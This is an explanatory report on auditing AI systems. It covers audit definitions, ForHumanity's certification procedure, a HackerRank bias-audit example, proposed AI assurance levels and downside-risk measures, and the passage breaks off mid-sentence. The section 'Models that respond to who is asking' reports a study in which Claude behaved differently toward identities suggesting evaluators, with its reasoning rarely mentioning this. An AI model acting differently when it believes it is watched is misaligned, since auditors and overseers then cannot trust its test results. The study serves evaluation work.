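# Auditing AI systems: independence, residual risk and disclosures that inform or deceive

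## What an AI audit is and why outsiders are asked to do it

In an AI audit, an auditor systematically checks an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The idea comes from financial auditing, in which an outside accounting firm examines a company's books so that investors can rely on them without checking the books themselves. AI auditors try to do the same for people who depend on a system they cannot inspect, such as patients, job applicants, insurers and businesses that build on it.

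### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives a standard definition of an audit. Someone independent systematically gathers objective evidence, judges how far the auditee meets the criteria, and documents the process. The auditee is the organisation being audited. The criteria are the requirements it has to meet, which may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or its own policies. Evidence means records, statements of fact and other verifiable information relevant to the criteria. The auditor compares the evidence with each criterion to reach a finding of conformity or nonconformity, then bases the conclusion on all the findings.

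Suppose a software company sells hospitals a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The company is the auditee. One criterion might be that a pharmacist reviews a sample of the chatbot's answers every month. The auditor asks for the signed reviews, finds them for only nine months out of twelve, and records a nonconformity. Auditors also have to specify which version of the chatbot and which of the company's processes they are examining. They call this the target of evaluation.

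Accountants give a prominent place to the people who read the conclusion, whom ISO's definition does not mention. According to APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), an Australian text, the practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that raises the confidence of "the intended users other than the responsible party". Accountants call that confidence assurance. *Taxonomy*, a short paper by Carrier and Brown (2021) for the non-profit ForHumanity, applies the same idea to AI. It says the auditor acts for the intended users, often the public, and is liable to them for falsely stating that the auditee complies. In the chatbot's case, the intended users include the patients, who will probably never meet the auditor.

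Not everyone uses the word so strictly. *AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit as any independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, provided that its aim is accountability. It considers assessors independent if they are operationally distinct from the team that built the system. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, a US government agency, also reserves the word for independent evaluations. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) requires much more: formal access to the system, public criteria that allow an unambiguous verdict, trained and accredited auditors, and at least partial publication of the result. All six co-authors list an affiliation with BABL AI, a firm whose staff have carried out such audits, so they have a stake in a definition that favours professionals. Still, the narrower kind of audit is more useful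 to a hospital deciding whether to buy the chatbot, because the hospital needs to know that somebody examined the system from the inside and reached a verdict.

### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a general vocabulary for checks, classifies them by the interest of whoever performs them. A first-party check is one the provider makes of its own product or organisation. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital examining a chatbot before signing a contract. A third-party check comes from a body, such as an outside audit firm, that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

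If the software company pays a consultant to test the chatbot and controls the work, the check is still first-party. The labels describe roles, so a third-party auditor may well take a fee from the company it audits, as financial auditors normally do.

Sources differ on who counts as a first, second or third party. ISO/IEC counts regulators that protect consumers as second parties because they represent users, while ISO's auditing guidelines list statutory and regulatory audits under third-party audits. NTIA's second parties can include contractors, who would often be first parties under ISO/IEC's rule. Anyone who reads that a product has passed a "second-party audit" should find out whose interests the auditor represented.

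### What an audit is not

Several other activities produce evidence about the same chatbot, and companies sometimes describe them as audits.

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do. Testers might ask the chatbot a thousand dosage questions and report that it answers 960 correctly. That number becomes an audit finding only when someone has stated how many correct answers are enough. It also doesn't show whether the company would notice if an update made the answers worse. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against judging a whole organisation from tests of one component, since risk also comes from the surrounding software, the hardware and how the company makes decisions. They distinguish evaluation, which measures or analyses properties, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, and propose audits that include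 both.

In red-teaming, testers play the adversary. They might pose as patients and try to get the chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose or reveal someone else's prescriptions. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is harder to interpret because a more skilled or patient attacker might have succeeded. An auditor can use the results as evidence and ask whether the company fixed what the team found.

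Internal audit is harder to classify. The software company's own audit department might check whether engineers followed the rules for updating the chatbot and then report to the board. Internal auditors consider themselves independent, and the profession's current definition, which *Standards Update Mapping new to old* reproduces, begins with "an independent, objective assurance and advisory service". Carrier and Brown accept this claim, while Lam and colleagues class internal audits as self-assessment. The two positions concern different relationships, since an internal auditor can be independent of the engineers and still draw a salary from the company that sells the chatbot. That independence may satisfy the board, but it gives a patient much less assurance.

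A consultant works for the client. If the client has no procedure for reporting harmful answers, a consultant can write one and train the staff to use it. Carrier and Brown describe this arrangement as a contract between two parties, with no public report and no duty to outsiders. A consultant who does this work before an audit is a pre-audit adviser and should not then conduct the audit.

Certification can follow an audit. ISO/IEC defines it as a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation has fulfilled specified requirements. An audit can find that the auditee falls short, but a certification body should issue a certificate only when the requirements have been met. The chatbot's maker could show its certificate to hospitals, but the certificate would cover only the scope written on it, and the body that issued it could suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC notes that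 such a formal statement is not in itself a legal guarantee.

Lam and colleagues also distinguish an audit from a risk assessment. A risk assessment of the chatbot might produce a ranked list of ways it could hurt patients, whereas an audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on.

### Why publication cannot do the job alone

Brundage and colleagues argue that frontier AI companies cannot replace auditors by putting their test results, safety procedures and chat logs online for anyone to examine. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Some facts are dangerous to publish, because a full account of a system's safeguards helps people get round them. Developers already withhold details of how their models might contribute to chemical or biological attacks. Other evidence contains trade secrets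 or users' private data. Companies may also keep their riskiest systems for internal use, where the public cannot test them.

The information companies publish also has gaps. Readers rarely learn the precise conditions of a test, whether the results would hold elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. Much of the published information also takes an expert to interpret. A hospital pharmacist could judge the chatbot's advice on a blood thinner, but would find it harder to tell whether its maker had trained it on the test questions.

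An audit handles confidentiality by letting a few outsiders see the evidence and a wider public see the conclusion. A ForHumanity essay in Communications of the ACM describes an auditor with a contractual right to demand what the audit requires, while the company keeps its intellectual property from everyone else, including competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The public could then read a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator would receive the full one.

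An outside audit requires readers to trust the auditor. Lam and colleagues use Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, as their source for the term "regress of mistrust", in which people who doubt the company begin to doubt the auditor too and ask for someone to audit the auditor. They also note that most audits of algorithms publish neither their outcomes nor their procedures, often because the client insists on confidentiality. Secrecy about the evidence is tolerable if outsiders can at least read the criteria, the scope and the conclusion. If those are secret too, the public cannot examine the audit any more than it could examine the company.

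Public scrutiny is still valuable. Journalists and campaigners can test a product from outside without anyone's permission, expose its faults and embarrass the company into fixing them, although they cannot vouch for what they could not see.

### ForHumanity and its argument

Ryan Carrier founded ForHumanity in 2016, after 25 years in finance. In the podcast interview *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, from Pondering AI, he says that at the time he was winding up a hedge fund that had used AI to manage money, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay had turned racist within a day of its release. He had sons aged four and six, and it frightened him that people in technology liked to move fast and break things, while people in finance "live and breathe risk management".

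ForHumanity is a US public charity with a sister association in France. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) dates the charity's first writing on independent AI audits to 2017. Its volunteers draft criteria that an auditee either meets or fails. The manual lists more than 1,500 contributors, while Carrier gives a figure of 2,500 from 98 countries in the interview. The organisation also trains and examines auditors, and licenses separate firms to conduct the audits. It wants governments to make such audits mandatory. A mandate could also bring the charity revenue, since ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems* provides for licensing the criteria to auditors and compliance businesses.

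Carrier's case for outside audits rests on four premises:

1. Developers promote the benefits of AI, so someone else must examine the downside. Carrier borrows the distinction from investing, where downside risk concerns only what can go wrong. The people who sell AI already describe what it is good for, and ForHumanity therefore confines itself to possible harms and to everyone who might suffer them. He does not oppose the technology. In his view, removing as much risk as possible is the way to get the most benefit from it.

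2. Safeguards leave some risk behind. This remainder is residual risk, and Carrier compares it to the side effects of a medicine. A drug may be well worth taking and still cause joint pain or, rarely, death.

3. Self-checking slips under pressure. Carrier believes that most people in companies want to do the right thing, and do it until they get busy or the boss wants the product next week. Then the compliance work stays half done. Pupils finish their homework because a teacher will look at it, and he expects an outside auditor to have the same effect on a company. For the same reason he would bar auditors from checking work on which they had advised, as Arthur Andersen did at the energy company Enron. Brundage and colleagues add that a launch deadline can push a safety team to narrow its questions or approve a system too early.

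4. Users can choose well only if someone tells them plainly what risk remains. Carrier's example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 (he puts it in February 2023). He imagines a launch notice telling people not to use it for diagnoses or court filings, and warning them that it makes up sources. Some lawyers might then have checked their citations. Terms and conditions do not achieve this, in his view, because so few people read them. He wants short warnings in clear language at the moment of use.

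Together, the premises support a sequence: reduce the harm as far as possible, have outsiders check the work, and tell users about the harm that remains. The steps can also help separately. An auditor could catch a neglected safeguard even if users ignored every warning, and a good warning could help people whose chatbot no auditor had ever examined. Carrier connects auditing and warning by making the warning subject to audit, since an auditor can open the product and see whether the warning appears. Later sections test each of the four premises against the evidence.

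AI audits are a pressing matter in December 2026 because outside scrutiny has not kept pace with AI's abilities and spread. In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Miles Brundage had founded AVERI to press for outside audits of the leading laboratories. The same month, Brundage and colleagues described four levels of assurance but judged the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

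## How a third-party audit is carried out

AI auditors do not yet have a common procedure. ForHumanity has written a detailed one for any organisation that uses AI on people, and Brundage and colleagues have proposed another for the few frontier AI companies. The two differ mainly in how far the auditor looks beyond the system the company submits and in how the auditor words the verdict.

### From contract to certificate

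ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) describes a procedure involving six parties. A government makes the law and decides which systems are exempt from audit. A non-profit, here ForHumanity itself, turns the law into criteria and trains auditors. A national accreditation service checks that audit firms have enough skilled people and money. The audit firm examines the auditee, which supplies the evidence and makes the required public disclosures. The auditee may also hire a pre-audit adviser to help it prepare.

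The auditee starts the audit by signing an engagement letter with an audit firm and defining the target of evaluation. The maker of the medicines chatbot, for example, would typically draw a diagram of every flow of personal data, from the patient's question to wherever the company stores the conversation, and mark the AI's place in it. The company would also have to justify leaving out any neighbouring system, and its description of the target must not mislead patients about what the audit covers.

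The auditor then examines only what falls within that boundary. In ForHumanity's *NYC Bias Audit*, a scheme for hiring tools, this means the systems named in the contract, and the company is responsible for submitting every system that needs an audit. A company could therefore submit only the product most likely to pass and not mention the others. ForHumanity partly addresses this by requiring several certificates at once. Under its UK data protection scheme, for example, a company that buys an AI component from a supplier has to show that the component has its own certificate.

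The audit firm first writes a plan that names the relevant law, the evidence it expects and any tests or site visits. The auditee pledges to disclose everything that belongs to the audit target. The auditor then judges each criterion as compliant or non-compliant.

What a company must do to comply depends on the verb in the criterion:

- "Shall" marks a requirement. The company has to meet it.
- "Should" marks a recommendation. The company can follow it, or it can document that it has declined, which risk it has accepted and why it finds that risk tolerable.
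- "May" marks a free choice. The company complies by recording which option it took, with the pros and cons.

A "compliant" verdict on a "should" criterion can thus mean that the company considered the advice and rejected it. ForHumanity's schemes also call for an ethics committee and an algorithm risk committee, but a company can instead assign their duties to one officer who reports to top management. The audit firm should then note in its report that this arrangement carries more risk.

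Each criterion specifies one of six types of evidence: a signed contract, past correspondence, an internal log or database, an internal procedure manual, a public document, or physical testing. The audit firm may substitute a type that gives more assurance, but not one that gives less. For physical testing, the auditor might read the records of how the chatbot's maker answered a patient who asked for her data, watch engineers restore the system from a backup, or inspect network traffic to see whether it is encrypted. A high-level policy does not prove that anyone follows it, so ForHumanity wants procedure manuals detailed enough to show that they are in use. Where the company had to make a decision, the auditor looks for minutes of the debate, the trade-offs considered and the residual risk accepted. A list of risks with no sign of action on them is not enough.

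The firm issues either a certificate or a letter of non-compliance at a closing meeting. It writes a private report for the auditee and a public version, whose content depends on the country's law. The report covers the scope, the software versions inspected, the dates, any departures from the plan and, if the auditee failed, its deficiencies. Patients may learn little beyond the result if the law requires little disclosure.

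A certificate lasts 12 months. The system needs a new one after a significant change, and may need one after a takeover of the company, a complaint or a regulator's intervention. If something goes wrong, the audit firm can send a written warning with a deadline. It can also withdraw the certificate after a data breach, fraud, regulatory action or a successful lawsuit about the certified system. Other grounds for withdrawal are missing evidence, a failure to monitor the system or keep it within agreed thresholds, drift away from its original purpose, and a material change in governance. ForHumanity lets the firm decide whether to withdraw the certificate, even in a case of fraud.

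The charity has kept the binary verdict in its more recent work. ForHumanity's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions* (2026), a January draft for the European Union, sorts hiring and management software into 14 uses, from finding candidates to dismissing staff. The company identifies which uses apply to its tool, and each use has its own criteria. A company can get this certificate only if an auditor also assesses it under ForHumanity's general governance scheme or its scheme for the EU's AI Act.

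### One criterion, from wording to verdict

HackerRank sells coding tests to employers, and one of its tools flags candidates who may have had outside help. In July 2024, BABL AI, a ForHumanity-certified auditor, gave its opinion on whether HackerRank had properly tested that tool for bias. *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) sets out the criteria and verdicts. BABL AI wrote the criteria itself, for a New York City law on hiring software. An audit under that law must at least calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). BABL AI added criteria on governance and risk assessment.

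The calculation has two steps. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the good outcome, which here means that the tool did not flag them. The impact ratio divides that rate by the rate of the most favoured group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most favoured group

HackerRank's tool left 79.8% of men and 78.4% of women unflagged. The impact ratio for women is therefore 0.784 ÷ 0.798, or 0.982.

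Under criterion Q.G.1, if a group's ratio is below 0.8, the evidence "shall show justification for why the disfavored group is disadvantaged". In the posted tables, only groups too small to count had ratios that low, so HackerRank had nothing to justify. BABL AI recorded a PASS for this part of the audit and for the audit overall. However, the criterion sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 could also have passed if the auditor had accepted the company's justification.

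Other parts of the same audit required more judgement. HackerRank did not know the candidates' sex or race, so it used open-source software to guess both from their names. BABL AI drew attention to this and to the limited data but did not change its opinion. Two of the criteria call for error bars and an allowance for wrong guesses, respectively, but the published tables have neither. HackerRank ran the test in May 2023, about 14 months before the opinion. The criteria generally require a test less than a year old at the start of the audit, or a reason why an older one is still appropriate. The published findings show a PASS on this point but don't include the audit's start date or a reason for accepting an older test.

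The posted tables also contain mistakes that any reader can find. They give Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.866, but dividing their selection rate of 0.762 by the top rate of 0.860 gives 0.886. One table lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women with identical selection rates, while another counts only 1,070 Black applicants in total. Somebody may have introduced these errors when copying the tables to HackerRank's website, and nobody seems to have checked the arithmetic on the page. The errors would not obviously change the verdict.

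### Judgement behind a yes or no

Even with yes/no criteria, auditors must judge how much evidence is enough. ForHumanity leaves that decision solely to the audit firm, which can consult a non-binding library of templates, thresholds and common mistakes. BABL AI's criteria also require judgement, since they contain terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently rigorous", which two competent auditors could interpret differently.

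Breaking a verdict into small questions still has the considerable advantage that readers can dispute specific parts of it. A reader who distrusts the HackerRank audit can point to the age of the test or the missing error bars, which would be impossible if BABL AI had published a single grade. But readers can only check a judgement if the auditor also publishes the reason for it. For criteria that ask for a "justification", the auditor has to judge whether the one given is adequate, and a bare PASS doesn't explain that judgement.

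Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would be a good test of ForHumanity's approach, since a binary certificate is of little use if the result depends on which auditor the company hired.

They also worry that companies will work towards a checklist and neglect the safety it is meant to ensure. Under their proposal, auditors would still start from predefined criteria, but would choose their own metrics and could widen the inquiry if they found something unexpected. That freedom makes audits harder to compare, but it is probably worthwhile for a new frontier model, whose worst failure may be one that nobody thought of when writing the criteria. A fixed list may be better for a hospital comparing two chatbots that give information about medicines.

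### Auditing a company as well as its models

Because Brundage and colleagues distrust verdicts based on a single component, they would make the company as a whole the main object of the audit. They call the mistake they want to avoid an abstraction error, and describe four ways it can happen:

- The company runs many models, including internal research versions and previews for partners, and the auditor sees only the best behaved.
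- The company changes the software around a model after the audit. It might loosen a filter or give the model a new tool.
- Each part is safe alone, but the whole is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm once it can use tools and carry out long chains of steps.
- The public product is well protected while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are not. A thief could run the stolen model without any of the company's safeguards.

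The auditors would study the company's computing hardware and governance alongside its AI systems. Hardware matters partly because unexplained computing time may point to a training run the company has not disclosed. To assess governance, they would ask who approves a release, what pressures those people face and how they handle incidents.

The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, poor information security, and harm from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This is reassuring about familiar problems, but past incidents are a poor guide to catastrophes that have not happened yet. The list also deliberately omits slow effects on society,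 such as people losing skills by relying on AI.

An audit this broad needs much more access than outsiders usually get. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's workings, such as the scores it uses to pick each next word. White-box access also includes the model's weights and internal activity. Auditors may also need a version without safeguards, to learn how dangerous the model could be if those safeguards failed. To audit the rest of the company, they need incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs and records of computing use.

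In January 2026, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access. Companies fear leaks, and auditors fear that companies will train their models on any test questions they see. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that guard against both. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one built on software from OpenMined, though only with small systems not in production. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

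### Limited, reasonable and higher assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and usually reports having found nothing to suggest a serious problem. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state positively that the auditee meets the criteria. BABL AI, which aimed at reasonable assurance in the HackerRank audit, describes it as a high level of assurance but not a guarantee that an auditor will always detect a material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of people who rely on the statement.

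Brundage and colleagues extend this scale to four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Access accumulates from one level to the next.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of one system; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that take skill to elicit; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
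| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuous | White-box access to all models; the right to examine anything; relevant internal messages | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs, if records of computing use are good enough | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
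| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; inspections at short notice by separate teams | Deliberate deception, as far as the verification tools allow | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised chips; unknown flaws in cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is useful, but it provides little information about the company's other systems, and the auditor has taken many of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues admit that some professions would not call such work an audit. Their early example is the review by the non-profit evaluator METR of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

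An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model being examined is the one in use. AAL-4 draws on arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think it might one day be used to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. They say in their summary that auditors at this level can rule out significant deception, but the list of what these auditors could still miss makes that claim too strong. It would be more accurate to say that deception would become very difficult.

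They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, provided that heavy investment began soon. They estimate very roughly that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Some co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain work if such audits were widely adopted.

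The levels are more informative than a plain certificate because they show how thorough the audit was. ForHumanity's certificate is based on a company's pledge of full disclosure and on evidence about one agreed target. A patient who sees the word "compliant" could easily assume the audit was closer to AAL-3.

The proposals also differ on how long an audit's conclusions should remain valid. ForHumanity's 12-month period suits a company whose systems and committees change slowly. Brundage and colleagues point out that findings about a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks. They would examine governance once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident when it occurs, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. Each certificate would name the model version and safety settings it depends on, and auditors would downgrade it when those changed.

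### Documents and people

ForHumanity's six types of evidence do not include interviews. In the chatbot example, the auditor can count the pharmacist's signed reviews and find that three months are missing, but cannot tell from the signatures alone whether the pharmacist read the answers carefully or signed a whole batch at once. To find out, the auditor would have to ask the pharmacist, and ideally a colleague too.

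Brundage and colleagues treat this as one of the main differences between their first two levels. At AAL-1, auditors interview key staff about the formal structure and reporting lines. At AAL-2, they talk to people in safety, security, policy and engineering to find out how the company makes decisions in practice, and compare the answers with release checklists and records of past incidents. Auditors claim to detect a gap between policy and practice only at this second level. BABL AI also interviewed HackerRank's employees, and for the risk assessment it accepted spoken testimony alongside a spreadsheet and notes.

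Interviews can also be unreliable, because a company may choose who meets the auditor and an engineer who expects to be punished for candour will be guarded. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the higher levels, the right to question anyone relevant. Documents are enough to show that a contract exists or that a committee met, but to find out whether a safeguard works on an ordinary busy day, an auditor also needs to talk to people and check what they say against records.

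### Models that respond to who is asking

Auditors also question the AI itself, but its answers may depend on the circumstances. Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models disclose that they are AI when asked, the phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. An auditor who tried only one phrasing could easily rank the models wrongly.

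Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues varied the user's identity in *user awareness in frontier models*, a study published by the AI research organisation Transluce in August 2026. They ran Anthropic's Claude inside Claude Code, a programming tool that includes the user's email address in the text the model receives, and added a short memory file with the user's name and occupation. The 280 identities fell into four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented ordinary Americans.

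Claude received the same 100 or so items from every identity in each of four tasks. It had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to requests that might be harmful. None of these tasks gave it a reason to respond differently depending on who was asking.

On average, Claude behaved slightly differently with well-known AI people than with ordinary users, and the differences were statistically clear. With the well-known group, it was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve the problems. Its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused borderline requests about equally often with both groups.

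Some individuals produced much larger shifts. When borderline requests came from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude treated them as suspicious 7.3 points less often than the average for ordinary users and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. For Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry, suspicion rose by 14 points and substantive help fell by 13. Zhong and colleagues also compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. When Askell was asking, 22 of the models expressed less confidence in their own predicted behaviour, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

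In another experiment, closer to an auditor's situation, researchers described 32 invented employees of leading AI companies as people who test models for misaligned behaviour. Claude's confidence in its own predictions fell by 3.82 points on average, more than twice the effect of a person being well known in AI.

Reading the model's reasoning would not reliably expose the problem. In the main Claude runs that the researchers checked, the reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 1.5% of trials and the user's identity in 0.84%. Claude mentioned these far more often with the invented testers. Across model families, newer versions mostly mentioned them less, but their behaviour still shifted.

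Tests still have value despite this finding. The study used fixed prompts and mostly measured models' statements about themselves rather than their performance on critical tasks. A shift of one or two points would seldom alter a verdict, but a shift of 13 points could, especially if the score was close to a pass mark. Auditors should run the same test under several identities, including ordinary ones, and keep their names and employers out of email addresses, folders and settings. Auditors with AAL-2 access could also compare the results with samples of real users' conversations, which are better evidence of how a model treats the public because no auditor took part in them.

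### The shortage of qualified auditors

Brundage and colleagues want audit teams with deep knowledge of AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. Few people have these skills, and many who have them own shares in the companies they would examine. Excluding all of them could leave too few auditors, so the proposal allows some to contribute if they disclose their interests. No lead auditor, however, may hold a direct stake in the company being audited. Recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical jobs as subcontractors. Since hardly any organisation has all the necessary skills, a lead auditor would assemble a team from several and take responsibility for the result.

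ForHumanity has a faster route to qualifying as an auditor. Its candidates take online courses, score at least 70% on short quizzes and sit a supervised final exam. This could prepare many people to check contracts, logs and committee minutes, but it would not qualify them to test whether a model can help build a weapon. ForHumanity says it may later require a degree and a period of apprenticeship.

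Standards bodies have begun to set requirements for audit firms too. In 2025 BSI, the UK's national standards body, published ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems. BSI presents it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. A standard can keep out incompetent firms without increasing the supply of competent ones. Brundage and colleagues advise governments that introduce audit requirements to monitor whether there are enough auditors, and to pay for training or encourage new firms if the work becomes concentrated in too few firms.

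## Downside risk: counting harm separately from benefit

ForHumanity's decision to examine only the harm AI might do, Carrier's first premise, departs from the international standard on risk management.

### Two meanings of risk

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000 and now being revised, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be positive, negative or both. By this definition, the medicines chatbot attracting twice as many patients as its maker forecast is a risk, and so is a run of wrong answers. This suits a manager deciding whether to enter a market, who needs to plan for good surprises as well as bad ones. The standard deals with risk "faced by organizations", so the objectives are the organisation's own. A company can make patients' safety one of them, but the definition doesn't oblige it to.

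ForHumanity took its one-sided sense of risk from finance, where downside risk covers only results that fall short of some benchmark. Carrier and Narayanan's *FH Risk Management Process* (2022) keeps much of ISO's process but covers only negative outcomes for people, society and the environment. It calls for input on these outcomes from outsiders as well as the company's staff. The company then ranks each risk by severity and likelihood.

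### Measuring the downside

Finance has two common measures that ignore good results. The lower semideviation, also called downside deviation, shows how far outcomes fall below a chosen benchmark c:

semideviation below c = √( average of [min(X − c, 0)]² )

Here X is the outcome of one case. The term min(X − c, 0) is the shortfall if X is below c, and zero otherwise. Squaring gives large shortfalls extra weight, and the square root returns the result to the original units.

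Expected shortfall is the average outcome in the worst share α of cases, for example the worst 5%:

ES(α) = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α

The function q(u) gives the cutoff outcome for the worst share u of cases. Many finance texts reverse the sign, so a loss is a positive number.

Suppose three versions of the chatbot produce the following results, in points of benefit or harm per patient:

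| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Always +10 | +30 in 95% of cases, −370 in 5% | −10 in 95% of cases, +390 in 5% |
| Average | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 87 | 87 |
| Semideviation below zero | 0 | 83 | 10 |
| Average of the worst 5% | +10 | −370 | −10 |

For System B, the average is 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 370 = 10, and the semideviation is √(0.05 × 370²), or about 83. An audit that reported only averages would rate all three systems equal and miss the one patient in 20 whom System B seriously harms. The standard deviation counts deviations above and below the average alike, so it distinguishes A from the other two but does not distinguish B from C.

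An accuracy score is an average of this kind. If the chatbot answers 96% of questions correctly, the 4% it gets wrong might be misspelt brand names or might all be doses of a blood thinner. The people in the worst cases may also have something in common. In the Pondering AI interview, Carrier points out that data scientists can make a model more accurate by removing outliers from its data, often people with disabilities or members of minorities.

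Banks have also used a cruder measure called value at risk. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains that value at risk is the minimum loss in the worst cases, while expected shortfall is the expected loss in those cases. If a fifth of System B's failures became ten times worse, the 5% value at risk would stay at 370, but the expected loss in the worst 5% would rise from 370 to 1,036.

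In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche object that value at risk for two things together can exceed the sum of their separate values at risk, which breaks a basic rule for risk measures. Suppose a hospital uses two chatbots, each with a 4% chance of −370 and otherwise +30. At the 5% level, value at risk shows no loss for either, because each fails in less than 5% of cases. If the two fail independently, at least one fails about 7.8% of the time, and value at risk for the pair is a loss of 340. Expected shortfall shows a loss of 290 for each chatbot alone. An auditor who examines one system at a time using value at risk could therefore report no loss for either and miss the loss for the pair.

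All downside measures are hard to estimate because they depend on bad outcomes, which may be few. *Mean-Variance Optimization Is a Good Choice* (2020) tested this on simulated and real investment returns. Portfolios chosen to limit all variation generally did better than those chosen to limit only the downside, even on a score that penalised only the downside.

An auditor who runs 20 test conversations with System B has a 36% chance of seeing no failures. B would then appear to yield +30 every time and look better than A. The standard deviation wouldn't reveal the risk either, since it would also be zero. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations, the auditor would need to run about 30,000. It makes more sense to look for failures deliberately, through red-teaming and incident reports, and then use logs of ordinary conversations to estimate how common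 they are.

Both measures also start from the net outcome of each case. If the chatbot saves a patient an hour but leaks her prescriptions, the benefit and the harm might cancel out to a score of zero. To count harm separately in ForHumanity's sense, the auditor has to record the leak without subtracting the hour saved.

### Whose downside?

If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose, the company may face a lawsuit and the patient may end up in hospital. In *Comments of ForHumanity In the Matter of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a submission to the US standards agency NIST, Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues (2021) separate these two kinds of risk. Corporate risk covers damage to employees and shareholders. Risk to humans covers users, customers and "unwitting participants", who may not know that the system affects them. They list risks to society and to the environment separately.

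A company can reduce its own risk without reducing anyone else's. Carrier and Narayanan list transfer as one way to treat risk. It makes a third party responsible for preventing the damage or recovering from it. Insurance is an example. If the chatbot's maker insures itself against claims, its worst possible loss shrinks, and an injured patient may be more likely to receive compensation. But patients are just as likely to take the wrong dose.

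ForHumanity's *Risk Management* claims that organisations will find they minimise their own exposure when they "maximize risk mitigation for humans, society and environment". This is plausible where victims can trace the harm to the company and make it pay, but much less plausible where the harm is profitable and goes unpunished.

Suppose the chatbot's maker sells records of patients' questions to a data broker for $2 million a year. Insurers use the records to charge some patients a total of $5 million more a year, and the patients never learn why. If there is a 5% chance each year that a regulator finds out and fines the company $10 million, the expected fine is $500,000 a year. Ending the sale would remove that exposure, as ForHumanity predicts, but the company would give up $2 million a year in revenue. If the sale is legal or nobody investigates, the company has no exposure to reduce,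 and the patients still lose $5 million a year.

On money alone, the company has a reason to stop only if:

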